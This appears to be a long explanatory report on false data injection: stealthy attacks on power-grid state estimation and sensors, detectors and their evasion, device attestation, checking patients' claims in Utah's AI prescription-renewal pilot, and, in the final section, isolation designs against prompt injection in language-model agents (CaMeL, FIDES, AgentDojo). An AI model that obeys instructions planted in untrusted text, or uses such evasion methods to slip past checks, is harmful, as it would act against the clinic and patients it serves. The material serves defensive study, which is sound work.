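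Suppose the three meters are usually off by about 1 megawatt, and the operator accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm. The threshold for the residual length is then about 3.0. Readings of 100, 100 and 110 give an estimate of 103.3 and a residual length of 8.2, which triggers the alarm. A common next step is to drop the reading with the largest residual and estimate again, which correctly gives 100.

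Readings of 100, 110 and 110 also give a residual length of 8.2, but the largest residual now belongs to the true reading, 100. Dropping that reading stops the alarm and leaves an estimate of 110. Trimmed loss can fail in the same way when it removes a true training record.

### A false change that fits the equations

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can avoid the alarm altogether. The attacker picks an error $c$ to add to the estimate, then adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

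$$(H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}W(z + Hc) = \hat x + c,$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x.$$

The attack moves the estimate by exactly $c$ without changing the residual, so the false readings pass the test whenever the true ones would have. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't help detect the attack.

This generalises the earlier example of a city where the north uses 100 megawatts and the south uses 200. Suppose there is a meter for each half and one for the total. An attacker who reports 120 and 180 has chosen $c = (20, -20)$, so $Hc = (20, -20, 0)$ and the total needs no change. To raise only the figure for the north, the attacker would again have to falsify two of the three meters, this time the north meter and the total.

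The attacker needs to know $H$, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and has to control every meter whose entry in $Hc$ isn't zero. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), a longer version of the paper, stresses that this is difficult. Maintenance and breakdowns often change the layout, the current layout is normally available only in the control centre, and many meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd that the test misses.

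An attacker who doesn't know $H$ exactly may still succeed with plenty of old readings, since these show which combinations normally occur together. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) uses such an attacker as a worst case, and states that the attack should weaken if the old data is scarce, inaccurate or out of date.

Liu and colleagues tried their attack on standard test grids with 9 to 300 *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They proved that on a grid with $m$ meters and $n$ unknowns, controlling any $m - n + 1$ meters is enough to carry out the attack. That is 823 meters on the largest grid, which has 1,122 meters and 300 unknowns. But an attacker who could choose the meters needed only four to falsify something on every test grid. Four are enough because a bus at the end of a single line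 affects only its own meter, its neighbour's, and the meters at the two ends of the line. Finding the four took a desktop computer about a tenth of a second on the largest grid.

Changing one particular unknown without changing the others was harder, but it usually took ten meters or fewer and always fewer than 40. An attacker limited to a random 30% of the meters could falsify at least one unknown about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid, but only about 10% of the time on the 118-bus grid.

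These results use the DC model, a linear approximation of how power flows. The full equations, called the AC model, are not linear, so an attack designed for the DC model generally leaves a residual in them. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) found that such an attack escaped the AC residual test only when the attacker knew somewhere between half and all of the grid's layout. In the paper's DC tests, an attacker with partial knowledge was the easiest to catch, because the changes were large and inconsistent with each other.

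The AC model doesn't remove the problem. If $h(x)$ gives the readings for state $x$ under the full equations, an attacker who knows the current state can add $h(x_a) - h(x)$ to the readings and make the grid appear to be in state $x_a$. Hoque and colleagues used this to shift the estimate of a voltage angle, one of the unknowns that determine where power flows, by 4 degrees on a 14-bus grid. The test statistic was 43.6 with and without the attack.

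### How many false sensors are too many?

The city and the single line both have three meters, but the line is better protected. *Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2018) measures this difference with the *security index* $\delta$, the smallest number of sensors an attacker must falsify to go undetected. For the model above, $\delta$ is the smallest number of non-zero entries $Hc$ can have when $c$ is not zero.

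An operator can detect any attack on fewer than $\delta$ sensors, and correct any attack on fewer than $\delta/2$. To see why the limit for correction is half as large, suppose two different attacks, each on fewer than $\delta/2$ sensors, could explain the same readings. The difference between them would be a change that fits the equations and involves fewer than $\delta$ sensors. By the definition of $\delta$, no such change exists, so only one attack on fewer than $\delta/2$ sensors can explain the readings.

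| System | Sensors | Security index | False sensors always detectable | False sensors always correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| City with north, south and total | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Example from Tang and colleagues | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 300-bus test grid | 1,122 | At most 4 | At most 3 | At most 1 |

The last row follows from the four-meter attack. A grid with over a thousand meters can be as weak as one with a handful, because a distant meter doesn't help check the end of a particular line. Adding meters helps only if they measure something the weakest place affects.

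*Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks* (2016) draws a parallel with error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits to a message so that a receiver can repair it. An engineer can design a code so that any two messages differ in many digits, but can't choose a power grid's equations as freely, because they come from wiring designed to deliver electricity.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended the idea to systems that change over time. The state evolves as $x^{(t+1)} = Ax^{(t)}$, and the sensors report $Cx^{(t)}$ plus whatever the attacker adds. An operator with $T$ rounds of readings can correct any $q$ false sensors exactly when, for every non-zero $v$,

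$$\big|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cv)\cup\mathrm{supp}(CAv)\cup\dots\cup\mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}v)\,\big| > 2q.$$

Here $v$ is a difference between two possible starting states, and the left side counts the sensors that this difference would affect in at least one of the $T$ rounds. The smallest such count takes the place of $\delta$, so false readings can still be corrected if they come from fewer than half that many sensors.

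Comparing readings over time helps because a change that affects one sensor now may affect others later. A surge of water in a river reaches one gauge and then the next, so someone who invents a surge upstream also has to falsify the downstream gauges at the right moments. With $p$ sensors, the operator can never be sure of correcting more than $\lceil p/2 - 1\rceil$ false ones, such as one of three or three of seven. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems reach this maximum, if the entries in the matrices that describe them could be any numbers. The matrices for real networks have many entries that are exactly zero because distant parts aren't connected, so these networks can easily be among the exceptions.

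Finding the false sensors is also slow in general, because the operator must find the smallest set that explains the readings. Fawzi and colleagues replaced this search with a much faster method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of their number. For three meters on one line, the faster method picks the median reading. In other systems, it may correct fewer attacks than the slower search.

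### What physics adds

An attack of the form $Hc$ satisfies the equations for a single moment, but it may still break other physical rules, such as limits on how fast a quantity can change. At the Paris airport, the temperature was plausible, but it rose suspiciously fast.

Comparing sensors that measure related quantities can also reveal a false reading. If a car's GPS shows it moving faster than its wheel sensor does, one of the two sensors is faulty or under attack (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016, *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*). With only two sensors, the mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. Related readings can also help explain how someone interfered with a sensor, as the humidity readings at Charles de Gaulle airport did.

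These checks do little against a *replay attack*, in which the attacker records genuine readings and plays them back while the real system does something else. The old readings satisfy every physical rule because they were once true. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains that, under some conditions, a detector that compares readings with predictions catches replays no more often than it raises false alarms.

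An operator who controls the system can test for replayed readings with a *watermark*, a test signal made of small random changes that the controller adds to its commands and keeps secret. Genuine readings reflect the current changes, while replayed readings reflect those made when they were recorded. When the operator subtracts the expected response from replayed readings, a trace of the test signal remains.

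The test signal disturbs the system it protects. As *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes, a stronger signal generally makes replays easier to detect but control less accurate. Varying the signal's strength can reduce the disturbance. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) mentions an earlier method that does this according to operating conditions and the detector's confidence.

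Some sensors can run a similar test themselves. Radar, ultrasonic and some wheel-speed sensors are *active*, meaning they send out energy and measure what comes back. Shoukry and colleagues developed PyCRA, which varies the outgoing signal at random moments. If a radar stops transmitting for an instant, its echo should stop too. An attacker producing a false echo has to notice the change and react, and no equipment can do that instantly. PyCRA assumes that the attacker can't touch the sensor or the object it measures.

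Test signals protect factories and cars better than they protect the weather data in a demand forecast. A thermometer is *passive*, meaning it sends out no signal, and a weather service can't briefly change the weather to see whether the reading follows.

### Staying below the alarm

Any test that compares readings with a threshold tolerates errors small enough to stay below it. In the three-meter example, if the other two readings are exact, one meter can be wrong by up to 3.7 megawatts without triggering the alarm, which moves the estimate by about 1.2. The longer paper by Liu and colleagues shows how an attacker can combine this tolerated error with a change of the form $Hc$ to do more damage.

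*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes two kinds of stealthy attack. In a *zero-alarm* attack, the attacker keeps every reading below the detector's alarm threshold. This can look suspicious, because a detector that normally raises a few false alarms now raises none. In a *hidden* attack, the attacker causes alarms at the usual false-alarm rate, so counting alarms does not expose the attack.

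A patient attacker can also build up a large error from small ones. Suppose a detector predicts each hour's temperature from recent readings and raises an alarm if the new reading differs from the prediction by more than 2 °C. An attacker who increases the error by 0.2 °C every hour stays well within that limit, but after 25 hours the reading is 5 °C wrong. A *cumulative sum* test adds up the small gaps between predictions and readings, so a long run of gaps in one direction triggers an alarm. But if the detector's predictions follow the recent trend, they soon rise with the false readings, leaving almost no gaps to add up.

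Lowering the threshold limits how far an attacker can shift a reading undetected, but it causes more false alarms. Suppose a forecaster checks 23 weather stations every hour with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 552 daily checks would produce five or six false alarms a day, which people would soon start to ignore. A rate of 0.01% would mean one about every 18 days. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this requires raising the threshold from 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations, which lets an attacker shift every reading about 50% further without setting off an alarm.

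Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues reviewed published detectors in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* and found that many did not limit what a stealthy attacker could do. They argue for judging a detector by how much damage remains possible at a given rate of false alarms, rather than by whether it catches some example attacks. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes randomly changing the detector's alarm threshold from one period to the next. Attackers then can't be sure how far they can falsify readings without triggering an alarm, and the operator gets fewer false alarms in periods when the threshold is high.

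### Detectors that learn what is normal

A detector can also learn which states are normal for a grid. Demand at each bus changes mostly independently, but the grid as a whole responds in only a few patterns. Hoque and colleagues found that six patterns were enough to describe normal operation of the 14-bus grid, which has 27 unknowns. Their detector measures how far the estimated state is from any combination of these patterns. A false shift in one voltage angle doesn't fit the patterns, no matter how slowly the attacker introduces it.

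They compared this with a cumulative sum test based on forecasts. The attacker made changes that did not affect the residual, increasing the error a little at each step. The table gives the percentage of attacks each test detected.

| Increase per step | Forecast test, 14-bus grid | Pattern test, 14-bus grid | Forecast test, 118-bus grid | Pattern test, 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
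| 0.05° | 60 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| 0.02° | 10 | 100 | 14 | 48 |

The forecast test raised false alarms in 4.5% of normal runs on the smaller grid and 6.7% on the larger one, while the pattern test did so in 5.3% and 1.1%. The pattern test is clearly better against slow attacks, but on the larger grid it still missed about half of them. Hoque and colleagues had predicted near-perfect detection there, using a simpler calculation that proved too optimistic.

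The attackers in the table were slow, but they didn't adapt to the pattern test. An attacker who knew the patterns could shift many unknowns together so that the result resembled normal operation. This would be harder for an attacker who wants to falsify just one angle, because on average 88% of a change to a single angle falls outside the patterns.

Hoque and colleagues directly tested how an attacker could adapt to another detector, a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules. They trained it on 1,200 normal and 1,200 attacked states of the 14-bus grid. The simulated attacker then tried many variations of a false change, kept the one the detector scored as least suspicious, and repeated this for eight rounds. All the changes satisfied the DC equations. When the attacker could exploit unmetered lines, the detector caught only 26% of the attacks. After retraining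 on examples of these evasions, it caught 53%, but its overall score on ordinary test data fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

The study also explains why published detection rates are often too high. Researchers commonly shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the test set contains moments almost identical to ones the detector was trained on. On one set of real recordings, the detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.88 when it was trained on earlier data and tested on later data.

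In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker even more knowledge. They used six years of hourly data from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Their model estimates how many people are walking along every street, although fewer than 2% of the streets' directed segments have a counter. It applies a conservation rule that people who walk into a junction must walk out again, apart from those who enter or leave buildings, stations and car parks. The alarm responds to unexpected counts and to violations of this rule.

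The simulated attacker controlled five counters, knew the model's parameters and alarm threshold, and used gradients to design the false counts. All the detectors raised false alarms in 1.1% of hours. The detector with the conservation rule raised an alarm after a median of 64 hours. Ten other detectors, and the same model without the rule, typically raised no alarm for a week.

If false alarms occurred independently at 1.1% an hour, there would be a 50% chance of one within 63 hours even without an attack, so the 64 hours are less impressive than they seem. In practice, false alarms probably come in clusters, so the typical wait may be longer, but an operator would have little reason to take this alarm more seriously than the others. The other detectors raised no alarms, which suggests that the attacker was suppressing even their ordinary false alarms. With the rule, a separate score for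 how well the alarms matched the attack rose from 0.28 to 0.57, so the improvement wasn't only chance.

The same problem affects a simpler attack that built up over 30 days. The detector with the rule raised an alarm within the first week in 74% of cases, but false alarms alone, if independent, would do so in about 84% of weeks. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues are therefore right to call this attack effectively invisible within a week.

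Their evidence that the rule limits damage is stronger. Without the rule, an attacker with one counter could make the model put 9.4% of the city's pedestrian traffic in the wrong place, compared with 4.3% with it. For an attacker with 20 counters, the rule reduced the share only from 62.8% to about 51%, because that many counters can report a false crowd that seems to move realistically through the streets. Most of the protection disappeared when the researchers linked places by distance instead of by streets. A more effective attack could do more damage than these figures show.

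Real changes can also look like attacks. During the first month of the pandemic, when the streets emptied, the detector raised false alarms in 42% of hours. Its threshold adjusts automatically, and it recovered in 19 days, while a detector with a fixed threshold never recovered. But a threshold that adjusts to real changes could presumably also adjust to a slow attack.

*Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of learning methods for power systems, still lists attackers who adapt to learned detectors as an open challenge. The results from Melbourne and the 14-bus grid support this, though they are better than the result for GenCast, where even an ideal detector missed nearly all the attacks.

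### What the theorems assume

The bounds on detection and correction assume that the operator knows the model exactly. In practice, $H$ is an approximation and changes whenever someone switches a line off. An outdated $H$ causes residuals even without an attack, and raising the threshold to tolerate them lets an attacker make larger changes undetected. Tang and colleagues also leave out measurement noise. With noise, an attack on fewer than $\delta$ sensors can still escape detection if it is small enough. Learned detectors use past data instead of the known equations, so they assume that nobody falsified the training data.

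Correction also requires enough reliable sensors to determine the true state, so it can fail even when fewer than half of the sensors are false. Melbourne's counters don't meet this requirement even when none of them is false, because most streets have no counter. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tried a method there based on the work of Fawzi and colleagues, and it did worse than most of the learned detectors.

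The most doubtful assumption is that sensors fail independently. The theorems count sensors, but an attacker may not have to break into them one at a time. The four meters at the end of a line might all report through the same substation computer, and a flaw in one brand of meter could expose hundreds of them. A high security index is then a poor measure of the effort an attack would take. Counting the separate things an attacker must break into would be more realistic, but an operator may not know which sensors share a weakness until someone exploits it.

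Chatbot conversations are the extreme case because all the readings come from one source. A patient who answers 20 questions has given 20 readings, and if the patient lies but keeps the answers consistent with each other, the effect is equivalent to adding $Hc$.

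## How can readings and statements be verified?

To catch false data that is internally consistent, an operator has to compare it with something the attacker doesn't control. Cryptography can reliably verify who sent the data without showing whether the data is true.

### How a device proves what it is

Attestation is the main way to check who sent a reading. For example, a weather service can use it to check that a temperature comes from one of its own thermometers. The manufacturer stores a secret key in a protected part of the thermometer's hardware, which can use the key to show that a reading came from that thermometer without revealing the key.

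1. The server sends the thermometer a fresh random number $r$.
2. The thermometer computes a *hash* $h$ of its software. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. It uses the key $k$ to sign the fingerprint, the random number and the temperature $x$ together, producing $s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(h, r, x)$.
4. The server checks that the signature comes from a thermometer it knows, that $r$ is the number it just sent, and that $h$ matches the approved software.

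*MADEA* (2025) describes a basic version in which the device signs only the fingerprint and the random number. Also signing the temperature prevents someone from attaching a different temperature to a valid report.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a valid report recorded earlier. If a separate company checks the reports, someone still has to confirm that the number is correct. *Freshness for Remote Attestation* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes two ways to do this. The server can give its number to the company, or the company can send the server the number it found in the report.

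Hacked software could report a false fingerprint for itself, so the measurement has to start with something an attacker can't easily change. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device whose first program is stored in read-only memory. That program takes the fingerprint of a second program before starting it, and the second program does the same for the operating system.

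Attestation would have seriously hindered the 1,000 virtual cars on Waze, because a script has no key from a genuine phone. It would also reveal any change made to a signed glucose reading between the meter and the cloud. But the protection is only as good as the hardware that holds the key. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues note in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) that isolating sensitive software on a device makes attacks harder, but that many studies have found ways around it.

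If someone did heat the thermometer at the Paris airport, attestation would not have stopped the false reading. The instrument was genuine and nobody has suggested that its software was altered, so it would have signed the 21.9 °C reading and the server would have accepted it.

Saito (2025) states this limit clearly in *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain*. Saito's system is for readings that pass through companies the user doesn't trust. Each reading contains the fingerprint of the previous reading and of one further back, perhaps three steps earlier. If readings 8 and 9 go missing, reading 10 still connects to reading 7, so the user can check the readings that survive. From time to time the sensor also sends signed evidence to a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to change. The system could also protect a training archive,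 because anyone who rewrote last winter's temperatures before the model's next retraining would break the chain.

But the system verifies only that nobody has changed the data, not that the sensor behaved correctly. Saito therefore assumes that any unauthorised modification of the sensor leaves detectable signs. This assumption doesn't cover someone who heats the sensor with a hair dryer, because heating it doesn't modify it.

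### When the sensor is a camera

Remote identity checks have the same weakness. A bank or clinic asks a new customer to photograph an identity document and record a short video of their face, and software compares the two. An impostor can hold a photograph, a mask or a screen up to the camera. The impostor can also use false data injection, replacing the camera's feed with a prepared video just as an attacker might replace a sensor's temperature readings.

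Attestation can help against a replaced camera feed if an approved app on a genuine phone takes the images directly from the camera and signs them. It helps much less on a laptop, where choosing another video source is an ordinary feature used in online meetings. It doesn't help at all when someone points a genuine camera at a screen or heats a genuine thermometer, because the device is correctly recording what is in front of it.

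Identity services can also test whether the video reacts to something unpredictable. The app might ask the person to turn their head at a random moment, or flash colours on the screen and look for the reflection on their face. PyCRA tests a radar similarly, by varying the outgoing signal at random. Recordings fail this kind of test because they can't react, but software that generates a face in real time might pass, so the test becomes less reliable as that software improves.

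The value of a test also depends on how common false videos are. Suppose a service checks 100,000 people, 100 of whom use false video, and its test catches 90% of the false videos and wrongly rejects 1% of the genuine ones. It rejects 90 impostors and 999 honest people, so only about one rejection in 12 is correct. If there were 1,000 impostors instead, nearly half of the same test's rejections would be correct.

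A service cannot easily tell which of these situations it is in. A successful impostor looks like an ordinary customer, so the service can count only the false videos it catches. A rising count could mean more attacks or a better detector. Laboratory tests avoid this problem because the researchers know which videos are false, but the tests can include only the kinds of attack the researchers thought of.

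Running the test on the customer's own phone also lets an attacker study the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works on the security of AI models that run on phones and similar devices. About a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs designed to fool the model, but none of the defence papers did. Research on other AI models does include such defences, so their absence from this review doesn't show that nothing would work on phones.

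### Checking a patient's story against a record

MedDialBench showed that asking more questions doesn't correct for fabricated answers, so a clinic needs a source other than the patient. Utah's prescription pilot with Doctronic is a working example. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, describes the pilot's checks.

An outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me, first confirms the patient's identity to a NIST standard called IAL2. This also stops one person from using several accounts to collect multiple refills, which would be a small Sybil attack. The patient then photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle, and software compares the name on it with the confirmed identity. Next, the system queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different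 dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

Patients must also verify that they are in the state, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. If that check relies on the location a phone reports, it is probably the easiest to defeat, since the ride-hailing drivers arrested in Shanghai had software for faking their phones' locations.

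The photograph is weak evidence by itself because the patient supplies it and could edit it. The Surescripts query is much stronger. A forged label for a drug nobody prescribed should have no matching record, and changing the record would require access to someone else's system. The agreement covers what happens if Surescripts has a newer prescription, but not if it has none. Under a more general rule for prescribing pilots in the state AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a mismatch in the patient's identity or record sends the case to a person.

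These checks establish who the patient is and what a doctor prescribed, but the chatbot still depends mostly on the patient for other information, such as side effects and recent illnesses.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) compares Surescripts, a record of filled prescriptions, with a full health record. Surescripts doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, allergies or notes from recent visits. A drug may still appear as an active prescription after a doctor has told the patient to stop taking it. A full record may also contain information a dishonest patient would leave out, such as a doctor's suspicion that the patient is passing drugs on to others.

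The office considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain the full record or arrange a free video appointment before the AI system renews anything, have Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these, or let it carry on as before. The office recommended encouragement, with Doctronic recording the reason whenever a patient declines. It argued that other services also renew prescriptions with limited information. Utah pharmacists, for example, may give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that a full record matters most for long-term illness.

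Encouragement is a reasonable way to find out why honest patients lack records, but it is a poor defence against dishonest ones, who can decline. The office expected a strict requirement to add little safety, partly because the pilot excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is weaker than it seems because the agreement's list of drugs includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum itself uses as an example of when kidney tests are relevant. However, the pilot also excludes controlled drugs, so patients have less reason to lie than they would for an opioid.

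For some riskier drugs, the office proposed stronger checks. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, the chatbot would ask about bruising, bleeding and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. A patient could avoid that referral by falsely answering "no". The office also wanted current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit at about 90 days, neither of which depends on the patient's answers. In its undated *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah lists improved health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot, but doesn't specify them.

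Even a full record can mislead. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press in a July 2026 story carried by KSL that patients' histories have often changed when he sees them again after six months. A record of a filled prescription also doesn't show that the patient took the drug. A record isn't independent evidence if its information came from the same patient, as with an allergy entry saved from an earlier chat.

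Taking a new measurement avoids some of these problems. One commentator in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic can't.

### Making lies cost more than they gain

Some claims, such as how much pain a patient feels, can't be checked against a record. The clinic can still try to remove the incentive to lie. *Strategic classification* studies how to design a decision rule when people will change their inputs to get the result they want.

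*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes classification as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and may spend money or effort to change an input, but the Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original input. In the paper's opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well and starts using the number of books to choose students. Parents then fill their attics with unread books to improve their children's chances of admission.

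Suppose a clinic gives patients a score for how much they need a treatment, and 50 or more is enough to get it. Getting the treatment is worth 10 to a patient, and each faked point costs 2. A patient whose true score is $s$ needs $50 - s$ extra points, so faking doesn't lose money, so to speak, as long as

$$2(50 - s) \le 10,$$

which means $s \ge 45$. Everyone from 45 up can therefore pass. At exactly 45 the patient only breaks even, and Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person wouldn't bother.

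The clinic could respond by raising the pass mark to 55. Patients can still add up to five points by faking, so only those with true scores of 50 or more can pass. The rule now selects the right people, but only if everyone who needs to fake does so. An honest patient with a true score of 52 fails and misses a treatment they need, while another with the same score gets it by spending 6 on faking.

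The higher mark also works only if faking takes everyone the same effort. If a well-informed patient needs only 1 unit of effort per point, that patient can add ten points and pass from a true score of 45 even with the new mark. Someone who needs 5 units per point can add only two points and needs a true score of 53. When lying to a chatbot takes almost no effort, no pass mark separates the two groups.

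A better approach is to rely more on information that is hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change some features of a message, but removing the link to a malicious website defeats the message's purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of how hard gaming was were inaccurate. In a clinic, a blood test is harder to fake than a pain score, but it isn't necessarily a good measure of pain.

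Finding the best rule can be difficult. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for *separable* costs, where roughly each state has its own cost, as with the number of books in a house. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can always find even a rule that is only better than its close alternatives, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same. These are worst-case results, so a clinic with a short questionnaire may still find a good rule.

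Another option is to keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that people can often work it out from past decisions. A patient who can restart the chatbot can work out the rule in an afternoon.

The clinic could also check a random sample of the patients who pass. Audit risk is the subject of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), and the example shows why it is attractive. Let $q$ be the chance of a check and $F$ the penalty for a patient caught lying, who also loses the treatment. Faking $k$ points then brings an expected gain of

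$$10(1 - q) - qF - 2k.$$

If the clinic checks one patient in ten and the penalty is 90, the first two terms cancel and nobody gains by faking. The pass mark can stay at 50, so honest patients with scores of 50 to 54 still get the treatment. If the clinic checks half of the patients, a penalty of 10 is enough.

This works only if the check reveals the truth, so clinics would still need blood tests or examinations, but fewer of them. Mistaken checks would punish honest patients, and a clinic that threatened severe penalties might frighten people into hiding embarrassing facts. Penalties also require knowing who lied, so an audit does little to deter an anonymous trader who can delete the account. That is one reason to confirm identity, although doing so doesn't show that a statement is true.

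### What verification costs

Strict verification requirements exclude honest people. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and national estimates range from about 10% to 25%. Many of these adults may have no full medical record to retrieve, yet they are among the people an online renewal service could help most.

Protected hardware for keys is normally too expensive for most small connected devices, according to *MADEA*. Software-only attestation runs on existing devices but needs reliable communication with the server, which is hard to ensure during an attack. A navigation app that accepted only attested phones would lose reports from honest drivers with old phones. Birkholz and colleagues mention giving devices that can't be attested reduced access instead of excluding them. The app could similarly give their reports less weight,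 as Wang and colleagues suggested for phones without co-location records.

Verification also costs money. Under the agreement, Doctronic must pay for identity checks itself. But Medical Economics (2026) reports that the company charges patients $4 per renewal, which it has said covers verifying identity and retrieving medical records. The fee seems hard to reconcile with the agreement, though few people will give up a prescription over $4.

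The loss of privacy may matter more. A patient who wants a refill of an allergy tablet might have to share a full medical record that also reveals a history of depression. If a device signs everything with the same key, a server can recognise it each time, even if its owner never gives a name. Many devices could share one key to prevent this, but an attacker who extracted that key could imitate all of them.

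Finally, verification makes a service dependent on whoever keeps the keys and records. A server can't recognise approved software unless someone, usually the manufacturer, supplies the correct fingerprints. Several services may also rely on the same database. August AI, which has its own refill pilot in Utah, also compares requests with Surescripts data, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). If Surescripts has the wrong dose for a patient, both services will check requests against that wrong dose. A patient who reports the correct dose then looks much like one who is lying, and a doctor has to find out whether the patient or the record is wrong.

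## How should a system act when an input may be false?

When a patient reports one dose and the record shows another, somebody may have to act before the clinic finds out which is right. Other false inputs will pass every check, and the harm they can do depends on what the system lets an unverified input change.

Huawei's 2018 white paper describes four ways to limit this harm in a system where a separate decision module can accept or reject a model's output. *Isolation* restricts which parts of the system can affect one another. *Detection* monitors for attacks and hands control to a person when the risk is high. *Failsafe* means falling back on fixed rules or manual work when the model isn't certain enough. *Redundancy* means using several models, so that one model's mistake doesn't decide the outcome. The paper gives each idea a few sentences and tests none of them. Language models have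 since made isolation harder and more important.

### Reading without acting

Isolation is harder with a language model because the model can treat a sentence in a patient's answer as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

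One design they describe uses two models. The *privileged* model can use tools, such as a prescription system, but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads the text but has no tools. At the imaginary clinic, this could work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the clinic's instructions and plans the steps, such as extracting the symptoms and looking up the drug.
2. The quarantined model reads the conversation and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as "allergies" and "current dose".
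3. Ordinary software stores each entry under a name, such as DOSE. The privileged model can use the name in its plan but can't see the entry.
4. The software inserts the entry only when it carries out the step that needs it.

If the patient types an instruction to approve the request, the quarantined model may follow it, but it cannot approve anything and can only put a wrong value in the form.

CaMeL, the system introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further by having the privileged model write its plan as a short computer program before any untrusted data arrives, so the data can't add a step. CaMeL also labels each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the label records where the value came from and who may read it, and the software checks the labels before each action.

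The labels have to follow the data through calculations. FIDES, a Microsoft system described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, marks values as trusted or untrusted. If $\ell(a)$ and $\ell(b)$ are the labels of two values, anything computed from both has the label

$$\ell(a) \sqcup \ell(b),$$

which is "untrusted" if either value is untrusted. For example, a dose calculated from a doctor's prescription and a weight the patient typed is untrusted.

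A system can apply different rules to different fields. FIDES can require that a message's recipient come from a trusted source but allow untrusted text in the message itself. A clinic could similarly allow the patient's words in the doctor's note but not in the field that sets the dose.

Some plans have to depend on what the untrusted text says, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. In these cases, FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. That answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction.

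### How well isolation works, and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary system and none against FIDES with its rules switched on.

This protection made the system much less useful. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

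| Tasks | Ordinary system | Ordinary system with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of these failures were intentional. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the rules are meant to prevent.

The perfect security result also depended on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A clinic has no such list of attacks, and an attacker could exploit any field the clinic wrongly marks as trusted.

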